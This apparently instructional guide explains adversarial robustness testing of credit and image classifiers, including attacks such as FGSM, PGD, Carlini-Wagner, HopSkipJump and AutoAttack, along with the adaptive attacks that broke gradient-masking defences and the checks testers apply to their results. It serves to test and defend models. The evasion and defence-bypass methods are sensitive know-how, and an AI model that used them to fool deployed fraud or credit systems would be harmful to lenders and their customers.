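AI Verify, a free toolkit from Singapore, puts fairness, explainability and robustness tests into one report. AI Verify Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 Features* describes a framework of 11 principles with a checklist of 85 criteria, which the company fills in itself. Only those three principles also have technical tests. The toolkit treats the model as a black box and accepts models for tabular data and images, but not language models.

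The main fairness metrics compare error rates, or rates of correct answers, between groups. For explainability, the toolkit offers SHAP and two methods that plot how predictions change as one feature varies. It has two robustness tests for image models. AI Verify Foundation's *Image Corruption Toolbox* describes the first, which tests natural robustness by adding noise, blur, fog and similar effects at five levels of severity. The second is a boundary attack, which is also the only robustness test for tabular models.

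According to AI Verify Foundation's *Robustness Toolbox*, the boundary attack first adds enough "salt-and-pepper" noise to a record to make the model misclassify it. In an image, this means turning random pixels black or white. The attack then removes as much of the noise as it can while keeping the record misclassified. For the invented lender, it might start with an approved applicant whose score is 7, increase the debt until the model declines the loan, and then move the record back towards the original until the score is just below 5.

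The distance between the original and the altered record is a much more useful result of such a search than accuracy on the altered records. If the size of the change isn't limited, a search that works will find a wrong answer for nearly every record, whether the model is fragile or fairly robust.

The foundation designed the test for images and warns that it is "not well-tested" on tables. The documented settings include no budget, no limit on queries and no way to protect a field, so a company can't specify, for example, that an applicant has no control over age. The technical tests also don't cover attackers who know the model's parameters, poisoning, or gradual changes in tabular data. They can cover a little more than the model itself, since the AI Verify plug-in can run a whole pipeline, including preprocessing.

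The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Governance Testing Framework and Toolkit Summary Report* (2023) is a sample of the finished report. It covers a logistic regression that predicts whether a loan applicant will default. The company and the data are made up, so the figures don't describe any real lender, but the sample is good practice for reading such a report.

| Item in the sample report | Result |
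|---|---|
| Technical tests "successfully run" | 3 of 3 |
| Checklist | 32 yes, 29 no, 24 not applicable |
| Accuracy on original data | 50% |
| Accuracy on altered data | 26% |
| Gap between genders in false discovery rate | 0.04 and 0.01 for the two classes |
| Most important features, by SHAP | Loan amount, income, age, gender, race |

The "3 of 3" means only that the software finished running. The report gives no pass mark for any of the technical tests, so a company that wants one has to set its own. The report describes the fall in accuracy as "large" without giving a threshold, and it leaves the company to decide whether the fairness gaps are acceptable.

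The robustness result is hard to interpret. The report gives the drop in accuracy as 24.08%, but this is in percentage points, and the model lost almost half of its correct answers. The report doesn't give the size of the changes that caused the loss. It is also unclear why the model still got 26% right. Some of these may be records on which the search failed, and others may be wrong answers that the attack flipped to the only other option, which was the right one. The current version of the plug-in outputs the number of failed searches, which would help, but the sample report doesn't include it.

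The bigger problem is the starting accuracy of 50%. With two possible answers, a model that gave every applicant the more common one would be at least as accurate. No attack could lower that model's accuracy, so it would get a perfect robustness result while being useless. A drop in accuracy is therefore informative only if the model's clean accuracy is high enough to be useful.

SHAP ranks age, gender and race third, fourth and fifth among the eight features, but the fairness test covers only gender. Anyone reviewing a real report like this should ask for the results on age and race.

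The fairness and robustness figures also seem inconsistent. The false discovery rate is the share of the model's predictions of a given class that are wrong, and the axis of its chart ends at about 0.3. If the bars for both classes fit on that axis, at least 70% of all predictions were right, yet the robustness test started from an accuracy of 50%. In a real report, this mismatch would suggest that the two tests used different data or versions of the model.

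### What Dioptra adds

Dioptra, a free test platform from NIST, is mainly useful for preventing such mismatches. It can run attacks from other libraries, including ART, so its main contribution is organising and recording experiments. The tester registers the model, data, attack code and settings, and the platform stores them with the results so someone else can repeat the run.

This takes more effort to set up than a single library, and is most useful to an organisation that compares many models and defences or has several people testing at once. For one model, a script under version control and a careful log can do much the same job, but a bad threat model remains a problem with either setup.

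### Checking that a tool is still maintained

A test result also depends on how well the testing software is maintained. Owotogbe and colleagues found five active tools (ART, SecML-Malware, SecML-Torch, ASTRA-RL and LLMart), 22 inactive ones, and one, PromptBench, that its owner had archived. The median time from a project's first code change to inactivity was about three years, though the study gives 40.63 months in one passage and roughly 34.7 in another.

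A tool that is no longer updated may still be good, since a finished tool may need few changes. The usual problems are that it stops working with newer frameworks or lacks recent attacks. A tester can check whether it still works by running it on a small model with a known weakness, but needs some knowledge of recent attacks to tell which ones are missing.

Even with an active tool such as ART, a tester who runs into a bug shouldn't count on a quick fix. ART's developers took an average of 173 days to close an issue, across 903 closed issues. ART may also have become inactive since the study. OpenTrain, a site that tracks research code, recorded on 9 June 2026 that the project had last changed 180 days earlier, which is the study's borderline between active and inactive.

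As of June 2026, the latest release of IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) was 1.20.1, from 7 July 2025. More than a third of downloads over the preceding three months were of other versions, so "tested with ART" doesn't identify the version used. The version can matter because release 1.20.0 dropped support for two older frameworks, MXNet and the first version of TensorFlow, according to NewReleases' *ART 1.20.0*. ART's online documentation still listed both as supported afterwards. A bank with an old MXNet model would have to use an earlier release or wrap the model as a plain function.

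Owotogbe and colleagues recommend treating a robustness tool as a versioned part of the evidence. Combined with the rules for comparable runs, their advice leads to a record like this one:

| Record | Why it matters later |
|---|---|
| Tool, repository, and release or commit (the identifier of one exact state of the code) | Two versions of a tool, or two tools' versions of one attack, can give different results |
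| Versions of Python, the model's framework and other dependencies | An update can stop the test from running or change its output |
| Attack settings, including defaults and random seeds | A default budget or number of steps may decide the result |
| Checksum of the model file (a code that changes if the file does) | Shows that all three tests used the same model |
| Preprocessing code, row numbers and decision threshold | Allows a direct comparison of the three results |
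| Date of the run, the tool's maintenance status and known limitations | Helps a later reader judge whether the test is out of date |

The safest way to preserve most of this is to save the whole software environment as a container, a package that runs the same way on another machine. The tester can then repeat the test even if the project disappears.

An old environment also preserves old security flaws, including those in the testing tools. NVD's *CVE-2026-31229 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a flaw in ART versions up to and including 1.20.1. It affects a component for running tests on Kubeflow, a system that manages machine-learning jobs. If an attacker replaces the model file that the component loads, the file can run the attacker's code on the testing machine. Other tools that open models in Python's "pickle" format carry a similar risk,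 because loading such a file can execute code. Testers should check where a model file came from and run the tests on an isolated machine with no access to customer data or the live system.

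## Running the attacks and measuring robust accuracy

The standard evasion attacks differ mainly in what the attacker needs from the model. Some require its gradients, some its numerical scores, and some only its final answer. These differences are easier to follow with a model small enough to work out by hand.

### A credit model worked by hand

Suppose the invented lender replaces its formula with one whose inputs all run from 0 to 1:

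score = 2*a* − *b* + 0.5*c* − 0.2

Here *a* is income, *b* is debt and *c* is time in the current job. The lender approves any applicant with a positive score. An applicant with the figures (0.3, 0.4, 0.6) scores 0.6 − 0.4 + 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.3 and gets the loan. Say this is the right decision. The tester wants to know whether a change of at most ε in each figure, an L∞ budget, can turn it into a refusal. (Few applicants would want a refusal, but a test for wrongful approvals uses the same arithmetic with the signs reversed.)

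The most damaging change lowers *a*, raises *b* and lowers *c*, each by the full ε. The score falls by 2ε + ε + 0.5ε = 3.5ε, so the approval flips once ε reaches 0.3 ÷ 3.5, or about 0.086. At ε = 0.1 the altered applicant is (0.2, 0.5, 0.5) and scores 0.4 − 0.5 + 0.25 − 0.2 = −0.05. At ε = 0.08 no permitted change can produce a refusal.

### Attacks that use gradients

The lender's weights tell an attacker which way to move each figure. In a neural network, the gradient does the same job for the area close to one input. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step:

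$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\bigr)$$

*L* is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct answer *y*. The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient component. For the credit model the signs are (−, +, −), so with ε = 0.1 FGSM reaches the worst case, (0.2, 0.5, 0.5), in one step. It does less well on a neural network because the gradient changes as the input moves, so a direction that was right at the start of a long step may be wrong by the end.

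Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\bigl(x^t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x^t), y))\bigr)$$

The step size is α. If a feature has moved more than ε from its original value, the projection Π moves it back to that limit. Testers also clip values that fall outside the valid range. With ε = 0.1 and α = 0.025, the applicant's score goes from 0.3 to 0.2125, 0.125, 0.0375 and then −0.05. A fifth step would exceed the limit, so the projection undoes it.

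The strength of the attack depends on its settings. Ten steps of 0.005 from the original input use at most half of a budget of 0.1, while very large steps jump back and forth past the weak spots. PGD normally starts from a random point inside the budget, and the tester repeats it from several such points because one start may fail where another succeeds. An input counts as robust only if it survives every restart. The attack should return the most damaging input it found at any step, but according to *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), which describes a benchmark for comparing attacks, many libraries return the result of the last step instead.

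In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) used a fairly typical attack setup, with 20 steps of size ε/4 and three random restarts. The models were small networks that sort greyscale pictures of clothing into ten categories. The network with ordinary training had a clean accuracy of 91.61%, but under attack at ε = 0.1 it classified none of the 10,000 test pictures correctly.

The Carlini-Wagner attack of 2017 looks for the smallest change that works, without fixing a budget in advance. In a simple form it minimises

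$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + \lambda \cdot \max\Bigl(Z_y(x+\delta) - \max_{i \ne y} Z_i(x+\delta),\; 0\Bigr)$$

where *Z* with a subscript is the model's raw score for one category. The second term is positive while the correct category is ahead and drops to zero once another catches up. If λ is too small, the cheapest solution is to leave the input almost unchanged and still correctly classified. If λ is too large, the change tends to be bigger than necessary. The attack tries a series of values and keeps the smallest successful change. This makes it slow, often taking thousands of gradient calculations per input.

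For the credit model, the smallest L2 change is 0.3 ÷ √(2² + 1² + 0.5²), or about 0.131. It moves the three figures by −0.114, +0.057 and −0.029, in proportion to their weights. The L∞ attack moves each figure by 0.086, which is a longer straight-line distance (0.148) but a smaller change to income. The smallest change to this applicant's figures therefore depends on the measure, and the tester should report which one they used.

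### Attacks that use scores or decisions

An attacker who can see a model's scores but not its gradients is still in a strong position. With the credit model, the attacker can submit the original application, then raise one figure at a time and note whether the score goes up or down. This takes four queries for three figures, and would take 31 for 30.

An attacker who sees only "approved" or "declined" learns much less from the same queries. At ε = 0.1, there are eight ways to move all three figures up or down by the full amount, and only one returns "declined". The other seven return "approved", so the attacker can't tell which came closest. With 30 columns, there are about a billion such combinations.

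Square Attack, from 2020, applies the score-based idea to images. It first adds vertical stripes that change the pixels by the maximum the budget allows. It then repeatedly picks a random square patch, shifts its colours to the upper or lower limit, and keeps the change only if the scores move towards a wrong answer. The squares gradually shrink. Patches suit image networks because these process neighbouring pixels together. The columns of a table have no neighbours in this sense, so a tester would do better to change random sets of columns. Because Square Attack doesn't use gradients, it can also find weaknesses that misleading gradients hide from gradient-based attacks, a problem known as gradient masking.

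Boundary Attack, from 2018, needs no scores. Like AI Verify's test, it starts from an input that the model already gets wrong and works back towards the original. Boundary Attack does this in small steps, with some random sideways movement. On photographs, it can take hundreds of thousands of queries.

HopSkipJump needs far fewer, because it uses the decisions to estimate a gradient. Suppose the attacker starts from an applicant whom the lender declines, (0, 1, 0), and wants to get as close as possible to the approved one. The attack repeats three steps:

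1. It searches along the straight line between the two applicants by repeatedly testing the midpoint and discarding half the line. It arrives at the decision boundary at (0.24, 0.52, 0.48), which is 0.18 from the original. Ten queries are enough to locate this point to within a thousandth of the line's length.
2. It submits small random variations of that point and notes which ones the lender declines. If *uₖ* is the direction of variation *k*, and φₖ is +1 for a refusal and −1 for an approval, the average of φₖ*uₖ* over many variations points roughly in the direction that lowers the score fastest.
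3. It takes a step in that direction, then searches back towards the original for the boundary.

Each round brings the distance closer to the true minimum of 0.131. The second step uses most of the queries because each query returns only a yes or no.

### AutoAttack

With so many settings to choose, researchers who test their own defence can easily use an attack that is too weak and report a robust accuracy that is too high. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, proposed a fixed combination called AutoAttack, which has four parts:

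- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size (APGD)
- a targeted APGD attack that tries nine wrong categories in turn, with a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the model's scores
- FAB, a minimum-change attack, also aimed at nine wrong categories
- Square Attack, with 5,000 queries

The settings are the same for every model. An input counts as robust only if it survives all four parts, because attacks with similar success rates often succeed on different inputs.

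In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues tested a model that classified 46 of 50 images correctly. Under a plain PGD attack, it still classified 29 correctly, or 58% of the 50. They then ran two parts of AutoAttack in sequence. The first caused the model to misclassify 19 of the 46 images. The second, run only on the remaining 27, caused one more error, leaving 26 correct, or 52%.

Results from *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) show why a common standard is useful. The table gives an image classifier's accuracy under a series of attacks, with and without an add-on defence.

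| Attack | Classifier alone | With the add-on |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.57% | 86.36% |
| FGSM | 60.12% | 60.44% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 51.58% | 52.70% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 49.83% | 51.07% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L∞ version | 51.60% | 52.22% |
| Worst of the above for each image | 49.27% | 49.73% |
| AutoAttack | 48.18% | 48.10% |

The add-on does not improve robustness under AutoAttack, and it lowers clean accuracy by 1.2 points. A researcher who ran only PGD would report an improvement in robustness of more than a point. For the classifier alone, FGSM overestimates robust accuracy by 12 points compared with AutoAttack.

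AutoAttack became the standard largely because it needs no tuning and is hard to beat with a hand-tuned attack. *RobustBench* cites a large-scale study in which AutoAttack almost always gave lower robust accuracies than the original publications reported. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* presents a single attack, BETA, that matches AutoAttack on leading models, and notes that AutoAttack relies on several heuristics, such as restarts and variable stopping conditions.

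The standard version of AutoAttack won't run on a credit or fraud model that only approves or declines, because the loss in its targeted APGD compares the scores of at least four categories. The tester can still use ordinary APGD, a minimum-change attack and a random search, but should list these separately and not call the result "AutoAttack".

### Four ways to report the result

Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 test inputs right before the attack and 620 right afterwards. Its robust accuracy is 620 ÷ 1,000 = 62%. This is the most useful single number, but it depends on the attack's budget, ε. Durgule also trained two networks on adversarial examples, the first with changes of up to 0.1 and the second with changes of up to 0.2. At ε = 0.1, their robust accuracies were similar, at 72.98% and 75.26%. At ε = 0.2, the first network's fell to 8.35% and the second's to 68.24%.

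As in the spam example, robust accuracy counts all errors equally, even when some matter more than others. If 100 of the 1,000 inputs are fraudulent payments and an attack gets all of them approved, robust accuracy falls by at most ten percentage points.

Averaging results across several attacks can hide a weakness. *TASER* (2026) warns that an aggregate across attacks does not measure accuracy against an attacker who can choose the best attack for each image. If two attacks each succeed on 40 of 100 inputs, the average robust accuracy is 60%. But if the two sets of inputs don't overlap, an attacker who can use both attacks succeeds on 80, and robust accuracy is 20%.

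The attack success rate is usually the share of correctly classified inputs that the attack causes the model to misclassify, in this case 280 ÷ 900 = 31%. This rate doesn't reflect poor clean accuracy. If another model gets 600 inputs right before the attack and 540 afterwards, the success rate is only 10%, even though the first model gets more inputs right under attack (620).

The median minimum change is the size of change that is enough to defeat half of the inputs. It requires a minimum-change attack or a search over budgets, and it hides how the other inputs are spread around the middle. Take two invented models, each tested on five inputs that it gets right. The smallest successful changes are 0.01, 0.02, 0.086, 0.26 and 0.31 for model A, and 0.07, 0.08, 0.086, 0.09 and 0.095 for model B. Both medians are 0.086, but the robust accuracies are very different:

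| Budget ε | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 60% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 40% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 40% | 0% |

Model B is better if the attacker can change each feature by at most 0.05, and model A is better if the limit is 0.1. A curve of robust accuracy against ε shows this, so it is worth including whenever the budget is uncertain. The curve covers only one measure of distance and doesn't show how much work the attacker had to do. For black-box attacks, a second curve can show robust accuracy against the number of queries, which is more relevant to the bank with its five-attempt limit.

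The same curves are also useful for judging attacks. The benchmark in *Evaluating the Evaluators* runs many attacks on the same model and takes the lowest accuracy any of them reaches at each budget. An attack's score depends on the area between its curve and this lower limit. An attack whose curve is far above the limit is missing adversarial examples that others find.

Some researchers also record what happens during an attack, such as how quickly the loss rises. Durgule argues that this is a poor guide to robustness because the two adversarially trained networks had similar loss curves even though their robust accuracies differed by almost 60 points. This comparison is weaker than it sounds because the curves come from attacks at ε = 0.1, where the robust accuracies differed by only 2.3 points, while the 60-point difference is at ε = 0.2.

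### Sampling error

A test on 1,000 inputs only estimates the result for all the inputs the model could receive. If *p* is the measured robust accuracy and *n* is the number of randomly chosen inputs, the usual 95% margin of error is

$$\pm\, 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If the model still classifies 620 of 1,000 inputs correctly after the attack, its robust accuracy is 62%, with a 95% margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38 ÷ 1,000) = 0.03, or 3 percentage points. Halving the margin requires four times as many inputs, and reducing it to one point requires about 9,000. In the census tutorial from the previous section, the model still classified 26 of 46 people correctly after the ZOO attack, so the margin is 14 points.

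The demonstration on 50 images also has a margin of error of 14 points. Two parts of AutoAttack left 52% of those images correctly classified, while the full, stronger version leaves 59.53% of the whole test set correctly classified. The stronger attack appears to do worse only because the 50 images were harder than average.

Even a sample of 1,000 images can give a misleading robust accuracy. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports 62.3% for the image classifier Swin-L on 1,000 random images, while the RobustBench leaderboard lists 59.56% for the same model. Both figures use the same attack and budget, and sampling error can explain the difference.

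The formula fails when no inputs survive, because it then gives a margin of zero. In that case, the true share is probably below 3 ÷ *n*, where *n* is the number of inputs tested. None of the 10,000 inputs survived on Durgule's ordinary network, so its true share is probably below 0.03%.

To compare two models, the tester should attack both on the same inputs, so that an easy or hard sample doesn't favor one model, and count the inputs on which only one model withstands the attack. If there are 100 such inputs, the number each model withstands could easily differ by 10 or even 20 through chance alone.

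The margin of error covers only the choice of inputs, so it doesn't account for a weak attack. If the attack misses adversarial examples, the estimate of robust accuracy will be too high, and testing more inputs will make it more precise without correcting it.

### The best results on RobustBench

The public leaderboard RobustBench lists more than 120 models, tested mainly with AutoAttack. Its best-known tables cover CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories, and ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in 1,000 categories. The budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, so an attack can change each colour value by up to 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

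| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ budget | 8/255 | 4/255 |
| Test images | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Best robust accuracy | 73.71% | 59.68% |
| Clean accuracy of that model | 93.68% | 78.62% |
| Ordinary model, clean accuracy | 94.78% | 76.52% |
| Ordinary model, robust accuracy | 0% | 0% |

These records did not change in 2025 or 2026. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) noted in July 2026 that the newest model on the leaderboard dated from 2024. The CIFAR-10 record comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), whose model was trained on an additional 300 million synthetic images. Until then, the best result had risen fairly steadily, from 65.87% among models from 2020 to 66.56% among those from 2021 and 71.07% among those from 2023.

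On ImageNet, progress practically stopped earlier. Swin-L had already reached 59.56% robust accuracy in a February 2023 paper, and the current record is higher by only six images out of 5,000, far too few to show that one model is more robust than the other.

RobustBench depends on researchers to submit their models, so a leaderboard with no new entries doesn't mean that research has stopped. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) reports consistent gains on both datasets over a training method from 2023. But it still describes that method as the state of the art, which suggests that progress has been slow.

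The leaderboard has two columns for robust accuracy, one for the AutoAttack result and one for the lowest figure from any attack so far, and it's easy to quote the wrong one. MeanSparse has 75.28% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, which would make it the leader, but an attack adapted to its design reduces this to 73.10%. For another model, Stable Neural ODE, the figure falls from 71.28% to 64.20%. Bunzel ranks models by the AutoAttack column and so names MeanSparse as the most robust.

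RobustBench also restricts which models can enter. Croce and colleagues generally require a model to have usable gradients, give the same output for the same input, and run no optimisation while classifying. Defences that break these rules often make gradient-based attacks harder to run without making the model more robust. A company whose defence adds random noise to each input therefore can't use a RobustBench figure as a guide and needs a more demanding test designed for that defence.

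Robust models usually have lower clean accuracy than ordinary ones. Bunzel compared them with ordinary models of the same architecture and found an average loss of 7.9 percentage points for the 41 CIFAR-10 models with an exact match, and 8.5 points for the 30 on ImageNet. The table above compares the CIFAR-10 leader with a much smaller ordinary model, so the gap of about one point there probably understates the loss. The best ordinary models reach 99.5% on CIFAR-10 and 91% on ImageNet.

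Models with high robust accuracy can also classify images differently from people. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 images on which pairs of robust models confidently disagreed, then asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. The models used to make the images agreed with people close to 50% of the time, but this is nearly inevitable because each person had to side with one of two disagreeing models. Better evidence comes from 17 other RobustBench models that weren't used to make the images. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

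For someone testing a bank's model, the leaderboard is most useful for checking the testing setup. The tester can download a model with a known result, run the same attack at the same budget, and see whether the figures match to within sampling error. The records also give reason to doubt very good results. If a vendor reports 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, more than 16 points above the record, a weak attack is a more likely explanation than a breakthrough.

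## Checking that the result can be trusted

A model's robustness on an input can be measured by *r*, the size of the smallest change that makes the model give a wrong answer. An attack that succeeds with a change of 0.18 gives an upper bound of 0.18 on *r*, though a better attack may need a smaller change. A proof that no change smaller than 0.1 can succeed gives a lower bound of 0.1, which a better proof may raise. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, points out that a security guarantee needs a lower bound, while the usual test gives an upper bound.

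The same reasoning applies to a whole test set. If attacks leave 620 of 1,000 inputs correctly classified, and a proof shows that 450 of those are safe, the true robust accuracy is between 45% and 62%. The other 170 have withstood every attack so far but have not been proven safe. A tester can narrow the range from above with stronger attacks or from below with stronger proofs.

For the invented lender's linear score, the two bounds are equal because simple arithmetic gives the exact distance to the boundary (0.131 for the approved applicant). For a neural network, the bounds usually differ, and most reports give only the upper bound.

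### Gradient masking

A test can overstate robustness when the model has no useful gradient for the attack to follow, a problem called gradient masking. Suppose the lender rounds every figure to the nearest 0.01 before calculating the score. A tiny change in income usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. PGD stays wherever it started, and the test will probably record the applicant as robust. But the applicant is as close to a refusal as before, and the worst change at ε = 0.1 still succeeds.

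In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) identified three ways a defence's design can cause this and found a way around each.

| Cause | Example | How an attacker gets around it |
|---|---|---|
| The gradient is missing or wrong | Rounding, or cleaning up an image before classifying it | Run the real model, but calculate the gradient as if a smooth approximation stood in for the awkward step |
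| The gradient is random | The model alters each input at random | Average the gradient over many random draws |
| The gradient vanishes or explodes | A long loop processes the input before the model sees it | Rewrite the problem in variables that avoid the loop |

In the lender's case, the smooth approximation can leave the figure unrounded, since rounding barely changes it. The attack then finds the refusal as easily as before.

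Masking can also be accidental. One published defence calculated log(exp(*y*)), which mathematically equals *y* but made the gradients numerically unstable. Removing this step was enough to break the defence.

### Adaptive attacks and the defences they broke

Testers need adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence, because many published defences have failed against them. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), early work by Carlini and Wagner evaded ten proposed methods for detecting adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues then examined nine defences from a leading 2018 conference, all of which were said to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on masked gradients. The new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly, leaving the six with accuracies of 0% to 9% when used without adversarial training. Adversarial training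 itself showed no sign of gradient masking and kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

By 2020 nearly every new defence came with an adaptive evaluation, compared with about a third in 2018. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still got around all thirteen recent defences they tested in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, without needing new techniques. Many of the original evaluations had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, without redesigning it for the new one.

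One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network, so the output jumps when the input changes slightly. Its designers reported 50.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 when they combined it with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues attacked it in 100 steps, averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points near the image at each step. This smoothed out the jumps and reduced accuracy to 0.16%, which is worse than adversarial training without the defence.

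Another defence tried to detect adversarial examples by adding noise and checking whether the model's scores shifted unusually far. Its designers reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks. Standard attacks are easy to catch this way because they produce errors that are either unusually confident or very close to the model's decision boundary. Tramèr and colleagues altered each image until its scores matched those of an ordinary image from another category. The detector caught at most 17% of these images, and none after the researchers also adapted the attack to the noise.

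They conclude that adaptive attacks "*cannot* be automated". This limits what a fixed set of attacks such as AutoAttack can establish. In *AUTO-ART*, Talluri (2026) cites a later attack by Guo and others that outperformed AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. Talluri also reports more recent cases of masking, including defences that use an image generator to clean the input and some settings of TRADES, a popular form of adversarial training.

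A tester facing an unfamiliar defence can start by listing its components and identifying which one the result depends on. Attacking that component alone is often enough, and the simplest attack that covers it is the easiest to debug. If the tester doesn't have time to design such an attack, the report should state that the robustness figure comes from standard attacks only.

### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues also list five results that should not occur if the attack is working properly. If any of them appears, further checks are needed before anyone relies on the robustness figure.

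| Warning sign | Why it is suspicious | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats an iterative one | The iterative attack can make the same move and then improve on it | Plot the loss at every step, then try other step sizes and more restarts |
| A black-box attack beats a white-box one | The white-box attacker has all the same information and more | Look for rounding, randomness or other steps that spoil the gradient |
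| Success stays below 100% with an unlimited budget | The attacker could replace the input with one from another category | Repair the attack before using any of its results |
| Random changes find errors that a gradient attack misses | A directed search should do better than guessing | Try 100,000 or more random changes on inputs that survived |
| A much larger budget barely raises success | Every change allowed under the small budget is still allowed | Plot robust accuracy against ε |

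The census tutorial described earlier had a milder version of the second sign, when HopSkipJump did far better than the better-informed ZOO.

A common shortcut in black-box testing is to attack a separately trained copy of the model and try the resulting inputs on the original. Tramèr and colleagues warn that such attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they can't disprove a claim of 50% robust accuracy. A black-box attack that queries the original model directly is a better check.

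The test with an unlimited budget can be misleading on tabular data. If a fraud model relies heavily on the account's age, and the threat model doesn't let the attacker change that field, even a perfect attacker may fail on some cards. The tester should lift the limits on the fields for this check and restore them for the real test.

An attack with too few steps can also miss a weakness without producing any of the five signs. The evaluation of k-Winners-Take-All used 20 to 40 steps and no restarts, and Tramèr and colleagues note that restarts alone can often lower accuracy by 10% or more. A tester can keep doubling the number of steps and restarts until robust accuracy stops falling.

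Passing all these checks is still weak evidence of robustness. Tramèr and colleagues found no clear warning sign in the published evaluation of the noise-based detector, partly because it included little besides the detection rate.

### When the attack software is at fault

A model may also look robust because of how the attack was implemented. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), the full version of the benchmark summarised in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, tested 102 implementations of gradient-based attacks from six libraries and from the attacks' original authors. It tested them all on five CIFAR-10 models and a selection of them on four ImageNet models. Each implementation could use at most 2,000 queries per image, with each run of the model and each gradient calculation counting as one query.

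The benchmark scores an implementation by its "optimality":

$$\text{optimality} = \frac{A_0 - A}{A_0 - A^*}$$

Here *A* is the area under the attack's curve of robust accuracy against ε, and *A*\* is the area under the same kind of curve when the best result from any attack is used for each image. *A*₀ is the area if the attack never succeeded, which is clean accuracy multiplied by the budget at which the combined attacks fool the model on every image. If clean accuracy is 90% and that budget is 0.1, *A*₀ is 0.09. If *A* is 0.06 and *A*\* is 0.03, the attack's optimality is (0.09 − 0.06) ÷ (0.09 − 0.03) = 50%.

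Implementations of the same attack, APGD, had very different scores:

| Dataset and measure | Stronger implementation | Weaker implementation |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L1 (the sum of all changes) | Original code, 90.9% | ART, 26% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ | Original code, 97.5% | ART, 77.5% |
| ImageNet, L2 | AdvLib, 95.9% | Original code, 36.2% |
| ImageNet, L∞ | AdvLib, 97% | Original code, 39.1% |

In the L1 test, Cinà and colleagues traced ART's low score to its default of five restarts, where the original code has one. Restarts normally make an attack stronger, but here they used up the queries before the attack could try smaller changes. A tester with no limit on queries would probably lose less than the table suggests. On ImageNet, the original code used a different loss function from AdvLib, so it isn't always the safest choice either.

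The check with an unlimited budget catches some faulty attacks. With no limit on the size of the L2 change, one attack in the Foolbox library fooled the CIFAR-10 models on only about 38% of images, while others reached 100% on the same models. But the check can miss other faulty attacks. ART's version of APGD reached 98.8% in the L1 test, yet its optimality was only 26% because its changes were often much larger than necessary.

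A second implementation of the attack is a useful check. The tester can run both on a hundred inputs and keep the smaller successful change for each input. No attack in the benchmark had a perfect score, so combining attacks usually helps. The benchmark covers only gradient-based attacks on images, and its rankings may not hold for a credit model.

### Looking at the attack's path

Records of each step of an attack can help show whether it is working, but they show less about the model. Durgule recorded 20-step PGD attacks at ε = 0.1 on 3,000 correctly classified pictures for each of the three clothing networks. The loss levelled off before the last step, which suggests that 20 steps were enough. For k-Winners-Take-All, however, the loss fluctuated wildly, and PGD seemed to find adversarial examples by chance.

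Durgule also measured how closely the gradient's direction at one step matched its direction at the next, on a scale from −1 to 1. At the first step, the average was 0.758 for the network trained on changes of up to 0.1 and 0.198 for the one trained on changes of up to 0.2. Yet the second network is far more robust to changes of up to 0.2, so steady gradients are not a sign of a robust model.

The number of steps before the first wrong answer separated the networks most clearly. This finding is less new than it seems, because the share of tested pictures that a network classifies correctly through all 20 steps is its robust accuracy on those pictures against one run of the attack. The step count adds only how quickly the attack succeeded on the rest. The study also covers only one small network design and one dataset.

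### Looking for the weakest cases

Even a sound estimate of robust accuracy is an average, and it doesn't show how easily the weakest inputs fail. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, published in November 2026, looks for such cases with canaries, which are training examples that the auditor deliberately mislabels. The audit has four steps:

1. The auditor trains a reference model and picks the training images that seem easiest to push over the boundary. The measure is *m* − ε‖∇*m*‖₁, where *m* is the score of the correct category minus that of the runner-up and ‖∇*m*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of its gradient. For the lender's approved applicant, the same calculation gives 0.3 − 0.1 × 3.5 = −0.05, the score after the worst permitted change.
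2. The auditor replaces each chosen image's label with the runner-up category.
3. The auditor trains the defended model on the altered data and keeps the canaries for which it has learned the false label.
4. An attack tries to restore the true label within the usual budget.

The table gives the results for three kinds of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, with 1% of the training images as canaries and a budget of 8/255.

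| Training method | Robust accuracy | Success of ordinary attack | Canaries that learned the false label | Of those, share restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry | 51.31% | 36.82% | 67.40% | 91.10% |
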